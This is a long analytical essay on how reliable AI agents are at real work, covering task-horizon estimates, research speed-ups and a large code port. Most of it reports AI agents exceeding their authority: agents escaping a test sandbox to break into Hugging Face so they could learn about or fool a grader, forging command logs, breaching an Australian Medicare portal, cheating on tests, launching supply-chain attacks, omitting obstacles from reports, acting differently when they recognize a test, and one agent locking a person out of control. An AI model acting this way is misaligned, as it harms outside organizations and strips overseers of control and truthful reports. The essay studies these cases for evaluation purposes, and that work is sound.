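Naam estimates that METR-style horizons for the same models would be 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about nine and six hours, respectively, but METR didn't measure either. Naam extrapolates them from the Epoch Capabilities Index, using the rule of thumb that every five points double the 80% horizon. An error of five points would therefore halve or double the gap.

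The gap is smaller with a horizon that METR did measure. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes and 21 times Google's 9 minutes. This comparison probably understates the gap, since the agents OpenAI was using in October should have been better than a model from the spring.

Much of the remaining gap may come from whose working time each company assumes. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, and Naam says an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the code, a task they put at 16 minutes could take METR's newcomer 2 hours 40 minutes, which is close to Mythos Preview's measured horizon. The same adjustment would still leave a gap of about three times with Naam's extrapolated figure for OpenAI and four times with his figure for Google.

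Naam is right that a tenfold difference doesn't explain everything, but OpenAI's estimates of human time aren't good enough to determine how much remains unexplained. METR's human times have problems too. Witkin complains that they come from a very small and biased sample of the researchers' peers.

The two measurements also differ in what they count as a success. Unlike METR's tasks, an OpenAI researcher's request may be vague, and the researcher may find out halfway through that it was the wrong one. METR removes tasks that turn out to be faulty. If OpenAI's unaided rate leaves out every task in which a person stepped in, it also leaves out some that the agent would have finished anyway. Researchers may also delegate tasks the agent will probably fail, because they lose little if it does.

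These are reasons to expect lower scores on real work, and Google's description of that work supports them. In *How agents are reshaping software engineering*, Varun Mohan, who leads Google's coding tool Antigravity, says that engineers working on live products deal with unwritten agreements between parts of the code, services that depend on each other, and requirements whose gaps someone has to notice.

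Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. If METR's curve describes these tasks, and the two groups of tasks typically take about 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the geometric middle of each range), the rates imply these horizons:

| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
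|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 min | 13 min |
| October 2026 | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

In the October data, doubling the length of the task lowers the success rate from 46% to 35%. The odds of success fall from 0.85 to 0.54, a factor of about 1.58, so β, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, is log₂ 1.58, or 0.66. In March β was about 1, so the decline was less steep in October.

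On these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not far from the 3.6 months in METR's latest update. The 80% horizon would take about a year and a half to double. Naam's claim of slow growth may be right for the reliability an employer wants, while the length of task that agents can finish some of the time keeps growing quickly. But the 80% figures are much less certain, because they extrapolate from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. Naam had OpenAI's charts for several task lengths, and his adjustments raise the result.

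METR's figures and the internal ones can both be right, because a three-hour horizon on METR's tasks does not guarantee the same success rate on three-hour jobs in a company. A manager who needs an agent to succeed 80% of the time would do better to start with jobs that take an experienced employee about 15 minutes, then try longer ones and record the results.

### How unreliable agents can speed up research

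After 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's data and staff, METR reported on 5 November that the company was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. According to extracts published by thezvi, METR said the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI, used mainly to assist human researchers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and its cofounder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports.

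Agents that fail half their tasks could still double the pace of a research company. Suppose a researcher has agents run four experiments, each with a 46% chance of working. On average about two succeed, and the researcher discards the others. If checking all four takes less time than doing two by hand, the researcher saves time. This works because a failed experiment usually wastes only computing time, whereas the shop could lose customers after two failed releases of its payment system.

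The researchers' preferences fit this explanation. OpenAI asked 28 of them whether they would rather have its newest internal model, or a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024. All but one chose the newest model, Infobae reports. This is one of the few direct comparisons between an agent and an employee, but it shows only how useful the agent is to researchers who can judge its work and run many copies of it at once. A manager who can't read code might choose differently.

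Measures of output can also hide a decline in quality. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that coding agents must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers, though some of his colleagues disagree. He notes that eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. His calculation also assumes that each line is as good as before, so employers can't use it to judge whether quality has held up.

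Even if quality stays the same, more output means more mistakes. If 2% of a team's changes contain a serious bug, going from 50 changes a week to 400 means going from one serious bug a week to eight. Someone has to find them, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic by June. A team whose reviewers can't keep up can either review each change less carefully, which lets more bugs reach customers, or let the agents' work pile up.

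Staff surveys don't settle the question either. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that people who used Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive on average. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considered these answers very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little effort in informal polls. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized the sample size and framing of a staff survey in its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and noted that its past research had found it hard to get well-calibrated answers to such questions.

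### Why the port of Bun worked

Agents can handle a very large job when the people delegating it already have a good way to check the result. Bun is a program that runs JavaScript code, made by a company that Anthropic has owned since December 2025. In 2026, agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Bun in a different programming language, trying to keep its behavior the same. The work took 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

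That is almost 49,000 lines a day. The engineer would have had to read about 100 lines a minute to finish them in an eight-hour day, so careful reading can't have been the main check. The port depended on tests Bun's developers had built up over years.

Tests like these run a small JavaScript program in Bun and compare the result with the expected one. They check only Bun's behavior, so they work on both the old version and the new one. An agent can translate part of Bun, run the tests, and fix any failures before moving on. It can also give both versions the same input and compare the results, which helps it check behavior that the tests don't cover.

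Suppose an agent takes 5,000 steps to port a program and makes a mistake on 5% of them. That's 250 mistakes, far too many for one person to find by reading. If the tests lead the agent to fix 99% of them, two or three remain. The supervising engineer can then spend their time checking, for example, whether the new version is fast enough or which parts of the program the tests barely cover.

StartupCafe's *Google anunță modelul de inteligență artificială Gemini 4 Argon* reports that Google has used agents for similar work. They are helping to move code from C and C++ to Rust, including more than 800,000 lines of Zircon, the core of Google's Fuchsia operating system. Because many of these systems are critical, Google also audits the new code, both automatically and manually, and tests it on simulated hardware before using it in production. An operating system can pass its tests and still have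 a security flaw that they don't cover.

Mohan says that an agent's reliability depends on how well it can check its work. He adds that agents can't correct themselves effectively if the tests take 45 minutes to run or work only some of the time. By this reasoning, two companies could give the same agent the same kind of job and get very different results because one has better tests. The company with poor tests might also take longer to notice the agent's failures.

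A port suits agents unusually well because the old program already defines what the new one should do. The shop can't rely on its old program in this way to fix the double charge, because that program contains the bug. Its tests presumably passed on the day customers were charged twice, so passing them again would prove very little. Before delegating the fix, the shop's engineer could write a test that makes a payment time out and checks that the customer is charged only once. Writing the test might take longer than the fix itself, but the agent could then try fixes in a copy of the code until one passed, and the engineer would have more reason to trust that fix.

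## The Hugging Face break-in: capable agents outside their authority

Letting an agent retry until a test passes is a good way to get work done, as long as the agent sticks to methods its user would accept. In July 2026, OpenAI gave a large number of agents a security test that many couldn't pass. Hundreds of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how OpenAI would grade them.

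OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, is an outside account based on six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. OpenAI didn't pay them, but it set the dates they covered and could redact non-public information.

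### One program, one flaw

The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. Each of its 898 tasks requires the agent to exploit a specific flaw and capture a secret string, called the flag, from a target program. Each agent was instructed to use only that flaw and warned that any other method would fail, so its authority covered only one method of attack on one program.

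OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and from other agents. The agents could download software from an internal package store. In May, earlier agents had found that the ordinary credentials OpenAI had given them also let them leave notes for each other in that store, which nobody had authorized them to do.

Many of the tasks couldn't be solved as intended, because the flaw didn't lead to the flag. ExploitGym's creators put the share at 30–40%, according to Wijk and colleagues, while OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, or 22%. If the creators are right, models must have captured the flags in some of these tasks by a different method, and the success rate counted those tasks as solved.

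### From a missing file to a break-in

The behavior started on 8 May, during training, when an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive. It couldn't open them because it had no internet access, but it kept trying and eventually attacked the package store to try to get online. Four days later, an agent that needed a different file left a note in the store asking others to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and began replying.

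OpenAI gives this sequence for what followed:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents taking ExploitGym gain administrator access to the package store |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the evaluation, and they let it continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy agent traffic brings the store down; OpenAI finds the intrusion, rebuilds the store and resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet and set up a new message board |
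| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shares them |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents |

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found the message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 joined the attack. These are Wijk and colleagues' estimates from August, and Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) still used them in November.

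The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. They also obtained internal credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face founder Thomas Wolf said at the Slush conference in Helsinki that the agents stole no critical data, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*. That depends on what counts as critical, since most companies would consider the theft of private code and working credentials serious.

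People had several chances to stop this, but OpenAI missed or didn't act on the warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The clearest warning came on 27 June, when responders traced an alert to agents using the package store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Incident response leaders didn't grasp the importance of the message board even after the store failed a week later.

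### A check that didn't exist

Within hours of setting up the new board, the agents had found a way to produce the flag for any task without attacking the target. They could have submitted those flags and received full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and believed that a grader would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had cheated, although OpenAI wasn't using such a grader.

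The agents spent the next few days trying to fool the grader. Some tried to replace their targets with easier ones, and others looked for ways to alter their records. They became interested in Hugging Face because it might hold data from other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the grading worked.

Wijk and colleagues examined the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 cited getting information about the grader or access to it, and 89 cited finding solutions or records of other attempts. Most gave more than one reason, but learning about the grader was the main one for about 60%. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The outside investigators' focus on the grader seems to be the better explanation, since many of the agents already believed their tasks had no solution.

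Their count is less reliable than it looks, because they had AI agents classify the transcripts and didn't have time to check the results in detail. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were classifying.

None of these motives required hostility to Hugging Face. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was fairly cautious as it explored. That's somewhat reassuring about intent, but Hugging Face still had intruders in its systems.

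### The agents knew the limits

Wijk and colleagues found that agents often recognized that the attack was out of scope, and they found no case in which an agent concluded that it was part of the task. They checked only 10 to 30 transcripts for this, so they can't say how common this recognition was. One agent reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged the same limit but decided to go ahead anyway: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This makes the problem harder to fix than a misunderstanding, which better instructions might be enough to solve.

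A few agents held back. One refused to take part. Others took part in the break-in but still ruled out some actions on ethical grounds. One of these decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines, but kept using stolen credentials. Another asked the other agents for permission to email a researcher for access to a dataset, and dropped the idea when one of them vetoed the email because it would manipulate a real person.

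The agents also wrongly treated whatever the group accepted as permitted, even though they could state the limits their users had set. One agent found credentials for a cloud service and reasoned that it was free to see what they gave access to, because nobody on the message board had prohibited it. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered telling a human what was happening, and none did.

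### How competence enlarges the violation

The agents kept going when the job was hard, shared what they learned and found ways around obstacles, all of which employers usually want from workers.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI found that agents rarely gave up on a task and were more likely to join the message board and the attack if their task was harder or they had done more reasoning. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% were among the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

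The agents also organized themselves well. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. That second agent then gave out hundreds of assignments. Some agents agreed to experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined it. Wijk and colleagues think the group achieved things that no single agent of similar ability could have.

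Better skills can make violations more common even if an agent attempts them less often. If a is the share of jobs in which an agent tries to go beyond its authority, and s is the chance that an attempt works, then the share of jobs with a successful violation is

a × s

Suppose a weak agent tries to get around a block in 10% of its jobs and succeeds once in 100 attempts, so it gets through in 0.1% of its jobs. A stronger agent tries in only 2% of its jobs but succeeds half the time, so it gets through in 1%. Although the stronger agent tries less often, it gets through ten times as often, and it can probably do more damage each time.

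Running many agents at once increases the risk. If each of 1,200 agents independently has a 0.1% chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999^1200, or about 70%. This is the pass@k calculation again, except that here a success is a break-in. The message board increased the risk further by letting other agents copy a method without finding it themselves.

The same thing could happen at the online shop. Suppose the agent can't see the customer database, where the double charges show up, but finds an administrator's old password in the repository. A weak agent might report that it's stuck, while a stronger one might log in, find the cause and fix the bug. The tests would pass, the manager would be pleased, and the success rate would go up.

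Training can directly reward agents for acting outside their authority. OpenAI describes a task in which an agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a website that had no way to set one. The agent took administrator control of its computer, changed the time and got a reward. During one of the training runs behind the research model, agents probed systems outside their task more and more often.

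The agents also learned to falsify their logs, which managers might otherwise use to find out how an agent got its result. Wijk and colleagues found forged command results in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All the examples they found were small, obvious experiments, though they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors end up seeing. Both can be true only if the investigators read different records from the ones OpenAI means.

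### The Medicare portal

A few weeks before the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website while researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the case from documents the government released on 23 November. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then opened non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance program.

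The portal had rejected some of the agent's requests, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer," according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. His deputy, Richard Marles, described the agent's contact with the Institute's website in September as "entirely normal." That description seems too generous, because the agent tried to get non-public data there.

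The harm was small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, and the information it got included aggregate health statistics and internal file names. After reviewing billions of past runs, OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It notified the Australian government 29 days after that by emailing a public inbox for security tips, where staff noticed the message almost 36 hours later. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese criticized OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also ask why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

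Someone who had asked for this research might not have noticed anything wrong either, because accurate figures on medical spending look the same whether an agent downloaded them from a public page or broke in to get them. A human researcher who wanted the non-public figures would normally have asked the agency for them or reported that they weren't available.

### How much the test setting explains

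OpenAI points out that the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran under different conditions from its customers' agents. It had turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests because it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The agents also lacked the instructions and automatic review that OpenAI uses in Codex. OpenAI later ran that review on some of the transcripts and found it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. A new evaluation it built after the incident also suggests that the production setup makes such attacks much rarer.

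This is a good reply in the case of the Hugging Face attack. The agents there had a hacking task with no solution, a huge budget and thousands of other agents running alongside them. A customer who asks Codex to fix a payment bug doesn't create those conditions, so the 700 attackers aren't an estimate of how often agents misbehave at work. However, about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, so the problem wasn't confined to an experimental model.

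The reply only partly applies to the Medicare case. That agent was also internal and lacked the usual safeguards, but its task was ordinary research. A filter that stops hacking requests might not have flagged a question about medical spending. An automatic review of each action would have been more likely to catch the problem. The spreadsheet task in May also had nothing to do with hacking, and missing files are common in office work.

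The reply fits other developers' cases better, as far as their settings are known. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured security tests, and bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* reports, secondhand, that Google's Gemini got into three companies' systems during a security test in May. The reply doesn't apply to accidents in ordinary use, where customers ran the agents themselves.

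Even where the reply works, it shows how much the safeguards matter, and a customer may not have them. A company with its own harness doesn't automatically get Codex's instructions, and OpenAI says it recommends automatic review to customers. Monitoring also helps only if someone is willing to act on it. OpenAI estimates that its current system for reading agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but on 27 June its staff had two weeks' warning and let the agents continue.

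## Tests of whether an agent stays within its authority

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a test of whether its models would do something similar again. Anyone who designs such a test has to decide where the agent's authority ends, and different choices can produce very different results for the same model.

### A flag in the wrong place

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the test, which used some of the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the benchmark behind the break-in. Each task already had a flag in the program the agent was told to attack. OpenAI hid a second flag in a nearby system that belonged to the test's own infrastructure. Breaking into that system took real effort, but much less than the assigned task. Security researchers call this kind of bait a honeypot, and the agent is supposed to leave it alone however often its legitimate attempts fail.

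According to OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, running without production safeguards, went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The system card puts Sol's rate at 55.4% at maximum reasoning effort and 59.6% on a slightly updated version of the test, and Astra's at zero on both. Astra solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately, so in nearly all its runs it failed but stayed within its authorized target. An employer should much prefer that to an agent that succeeds by breaking into an unauthorized one.

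The announcement doesn't give the number of runs behind these rates, but OpenAI also reports that Sol solved the assigned task honestly in 0.3% of cases on the updated test at maximum effort. One success in 285 runs would round to 0.4%, so Sol must have had at least 286 runs if each one counts equally. Astra probably had about as many runs as Sol.

OpenAI says it didn't build training tasks to imitate this test, although its training does penalize cheating and unauthorized actions in other tasks. If so, Astra applied what it had learned to an unfamiliar setting, which is better evidence than good behavior in a setting it had practiced.

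Astra did worse when the barrier was more ordinary. In another of OpenAI's tests, agents doing office work run into an obstacle such as an access-denied error. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes in these tasks are mostly low, but they are much closer than a hacking contest to the situation of an agent that can't open the shop's customer database.

### A second test with the opposite ranking

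The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, got a much worse result from Astra before its release. Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of its runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Such attacks reach a target through software it depends on. Astra also deceived the simulated people who reviewed that software.

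AISI gave the agent a difficult security challenge in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that the agent also received a summary of earlier failed attempts. Other language models simulated every system and person the agent dealt with, so nothing real was at risk.

| Test | What counts as a violation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
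|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's honeypot | A substantial attack on the test's infrastructure | 55.4% | 0% |
| OpenAI's office barriers | Looking for a way around the barrier | 64% | 19% |
| AISI's simulation | A completed attack on an outside target | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Chance can't explain why Astra came out ahead of Sol in one test and behind it in the other. If Astra had even a 10% chance of attacking the honeypot in each run, it would almost certainly have done so at least once in 286 runs. Safeguards don't explain it either, because OpenAI and AISI had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking.

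The attack rate depended more on the instructions. AISI's original instructions didn't specify whether the internet was in bounds. In OpenAI's account of the study, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) under those instructions, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) after AISI ruled out the internet more explicitly. Help Net Security reports 29.2%, well above the 12%, perhaps because the figures come from different versions of the simulation or different ways of counting. Either way, its headline about a model "told not to" attack fits only the rare violations under the stricter instructions.

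That drop suggests that Astra often treated actions as allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited them. OpenAI describes the same habit in models doing coding work. The agent that deletes the shop's duplicate payment records makes this mistake. A manager can prevent some violations by stating the limits, but nobody can list every action that an employee would know to avoid.

The tests also differ in that OpenAI counts substantial attacks on the honeypot whether or not they succeed, while AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks. Sol's 6.3% may therefore partly reflect weaker skill at completing attacks. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because AISI also found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models.

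In the simulation, Astra tried to ask for permission in 81% of runs, which a manager would welcome. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. Astra got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and in 27% of cases it went ahead, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. An employee who asked for permission to deceive a stranger and got an out-of-office message wouldn't normally take it as approval, although a person might read "use your best judgment" as real discretion.

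### Real people on the other end

AISI built the simulation after agents had taken unsanctioned actions on the real internet, including in its own tests. In July 2026, it ran seven models on two simulated company networks, 122 times in total. It found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, according to its *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused. AISI hasn't found any resulting harm.

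Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of the 19 out-of-bounds actions, and Sol took the other two in a single run. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and Sol in 1 of its 35 (3%). The number of runs is a better guide here than the number of actions, because most of the actions came from one agent's sustained effort.

AISI had given the agents internet access so they could download tools. OpenAI (2026) reports that the instructions listed the networks the agents were allowed to attack and several systems they weren't, but didn't explain how they were allowed to use the internet. Sol's two actions involved real outside accounts and services. AISI counted the actions as unsanctioned partly because the task didn't require them.

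The programmer Simon Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising," given that AISI had allowed open internet access and disabled the filters. The setup did make the attacks possible, but it doesn't make them acceptable, because a human security tester with the same access would know not to trick strangers into running malicious code. In some runs, faulty instructions had led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within its limits. AISI says this doesn't fully explain the behavior, because agents exceeded their limits in other runs where they had what they needed.

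### CheatBench and ordinary shortcuts

An agent can also break the rules of a job without attacking anyone. In its routine security tests, AISI counts prohibited actions and other ways around the intended solution as cheating. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the models cheated without being prompted to, at rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with Sol at 12.6%.

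CheatBench, from the Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take shortcuts such as finding a hidden answer key or copying a competitor's work. Its researchers had noticed the problem in the Remote Labor Index, their test on freelance projects, where an agent might use an image generator to fake a 3D rendering. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* gives these rates:

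| Model | Chance of cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% |
| Gemini | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 75% |
| Grok | 78% |

Muse Spark had the second-lowest cheating rate, so any OpenAI model in the comparison must have cheated at least 39% of the time. That would be consistent with Astra's zero on the honeypot, because a model could refuse to break into a computer and still copy an answer it found in a folder. Copying the answer might not exceed the model's permissions.

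Mantas Mazeika, one of the researchers, told IT Brew that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes manage the problem, because developers have trained models to follow instructions very closely. This fits what AISI found when it tightened its own instructions. He also warned that smarter models may find new ways around such rules. A shop that wants a real fix for the double charge should therefore tell the agent not to change the tests, and then check whether it changed them.

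### How much a clean record proves

A result of zero violations still leaves room for a violation rate above zero. Suppose an agent has the same chance p of a violation in every run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no violations in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives

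n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, if an agent completes 300 runs without a violation, the 95% upper bound on its violation rate is about 3/300, or 1%. An agent that exceeds its authority in 1% of runs would still complete 300 runs without a violation about 5% of the time (0.99^300).

If Astra had about 300 runs on the honeypot test, its true rate on that test could therefore be as high as 1%. The five other models in AISI's July runs had no known violations, but they had only 44 runs between them, so the upper bound for the group is about 7%.

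To show that an agent exceeds its authority in fewer than 1 in 10,000 tasks, a tester would need about 30,000 runs without a violation. Even that rate might be too high for a large company. If its agents do 30,000 tasks a day, it should expect

30,000 × 1/10,000 = 3 violations a day

or nearly 1,100 a year. Only about one day in 20 would pass without any. The online shop, with perhaps 30 tasks a day, would see one about every 11 months.

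A rate from a test like the honeypot doesn't apply directly to ordinary work, because OpenAI chose tasks that would encourage an agent to cheat. Suppose 1% of a company's tasks lead to a similar dead end, and the agent exceeds its authority in 1% of those. If it never does so on other tasks, it exceeds its authority in 1 of every 10,000 tasks overall. But few companies know how often their agents reach a dead end, and agents can also exceed their authority on easy tasks.

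OpenAI has a more direct estimate for coding. It took 54,218 past Codex tasks from its own staff, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra redo that turn with simulated tools. An AI monitor flagged 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's for behavior that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to. At Astra's rate of about 1 in 1,600, 30,000 tasks a day would produce about 19 flags.

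In one flagged case, a user had asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications, a job much like finding the cause of a double charge. Without asking, Astra took a credential from a running service and used it to read the company's Slack messages. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than Sol, though it was flagged less often overall. The monitor can miss violations or flag harmless actions, and a job has many turns in which something could go wrong, so the true rate per job could be higher or lower.

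The rule of three also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the work the agent will do later. AISI's July runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left public messages and account details that later agents found and used. Running 300 tests with one kind of bait shows very little about how an agent would respond to another kind. OpenAI makes this point about its own result of zero, which comes from two planted services in unusually hard tasks. Varying the tests should help more than repeating one. Anthropic's Siren, which thezvi describes, puts agents in 26 sandboxes with various temptations to escape.

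### Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra and releasing GPT-6.2

Less than a month after launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI shelved its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says the new model hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Punto Informatico connects the decision to the kind of behavior AISI had found in GPT-6 Astra, which remained on the market.

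The decision is some evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, since the company gave up a new flagship model because of them. It also shows that good behavior doesn't necessarily carry over from one version to the next. A company that had spent months checking GPT-6 Astra on its own work would have had to start again with GPT-6.1.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Its safety results, quoted earlier from Zvi's review, showed that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Such omissions matter for authority as well as honesty. If an agent can't open the customer database and finds another way in, a manager who never hears about the obstacle has no reason to ask how the agent got past it.

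The new model is also better at getting past barriers. In December, AISI reported a test on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defenses. With their safeguards disabled, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra took control of the target systems in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 took a median of 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for GPT-6, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

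AISI had asked the models to break in, so the test doesn't show how often they would do it without being asked. The network also had no human defenders, and an error in its setup gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. But the result suggests that when a model like this tries to exceed its authority, it's more likely to succeed than Sol was.

OpenAI responded that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the public model has stricter safeguards against high-risk hacking help, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Those safeguards should make it harder for criminals to misuse the model, but they would do less to stop an agent from deleting payment records with permissions the shop gave it.

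In one early user's account, a safeguard contributed to the problem. Sy Campos, whose company was testing a security product, said a question about an old vulnerability triggered content filters and stopped the lead agent in the company's group of agents. A GPT-6.2 Astra agent then took over the group, froze the lead agent and locked Campos's cofounder out of his main way of controlling it. thezvi quotes the account, which is a single anecdote and can't show how often this happens.

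### When an agent recognizes a test

All these results would be less informative if agents behaved differently when they knew someone was testing them. An agent that recognizes a test might behave better to please the grader, or worse because it believes that no real person can get hurt.

Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned the possibility that it was being tested in 50.6% of samples at maximum reasoning effort. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo had only three days for its tests, and it concluded that low rates of misbehavior weren't substantial evidence about Astra because the model recognized the tests so often.

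If an agent recognizes half its tests as tests and always behaves well in those, but exceeds its authority in 2% of the rest, its measured rate is 1%, half the rate to expect in real use. Recognition could turn a high rate into zero only if the agent recognized nearly every test. Astra often reasoned about how OpenAI had set up the honeypot tasks, mostly about whether they were impossible on purpose, so recognition may have contributed to its measured rate of zero.

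The replayed Codex tasks provide some evidence against this explanation. Astra showed signs of recognizing a test in 9.6% of them and Sol in 2.8%. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had done so, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. But this check relies on what the models write in their reasoning. When OpenAI told models how to write their reasoning, Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%, for reasoning of similar length. A model with that much control could recognize a test without mentioning it. The LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* argues that some of the behavior OpenAI presents as better alignment may be a warning sign.

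Astra may have recognized that AISI's simulation wasn't real, which could have made its results look worse. It often considered whether it was being simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, its 29.2% result would be much weaker evidence of how it would behave in real work. AISI was still studying this when OpenAI published its account in September.

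Agents can also mistake a real system for part of a test. In one security test, Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told agents that they had no internet access and gave them a fictional target. A setup error had left them connected, and the target's name matched a real web address. An OpenAI model broke into the real site, apparently mistaking it for part of the test, and then found credentials and used them there.

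## Prompt injection: when someone else instructs the agent

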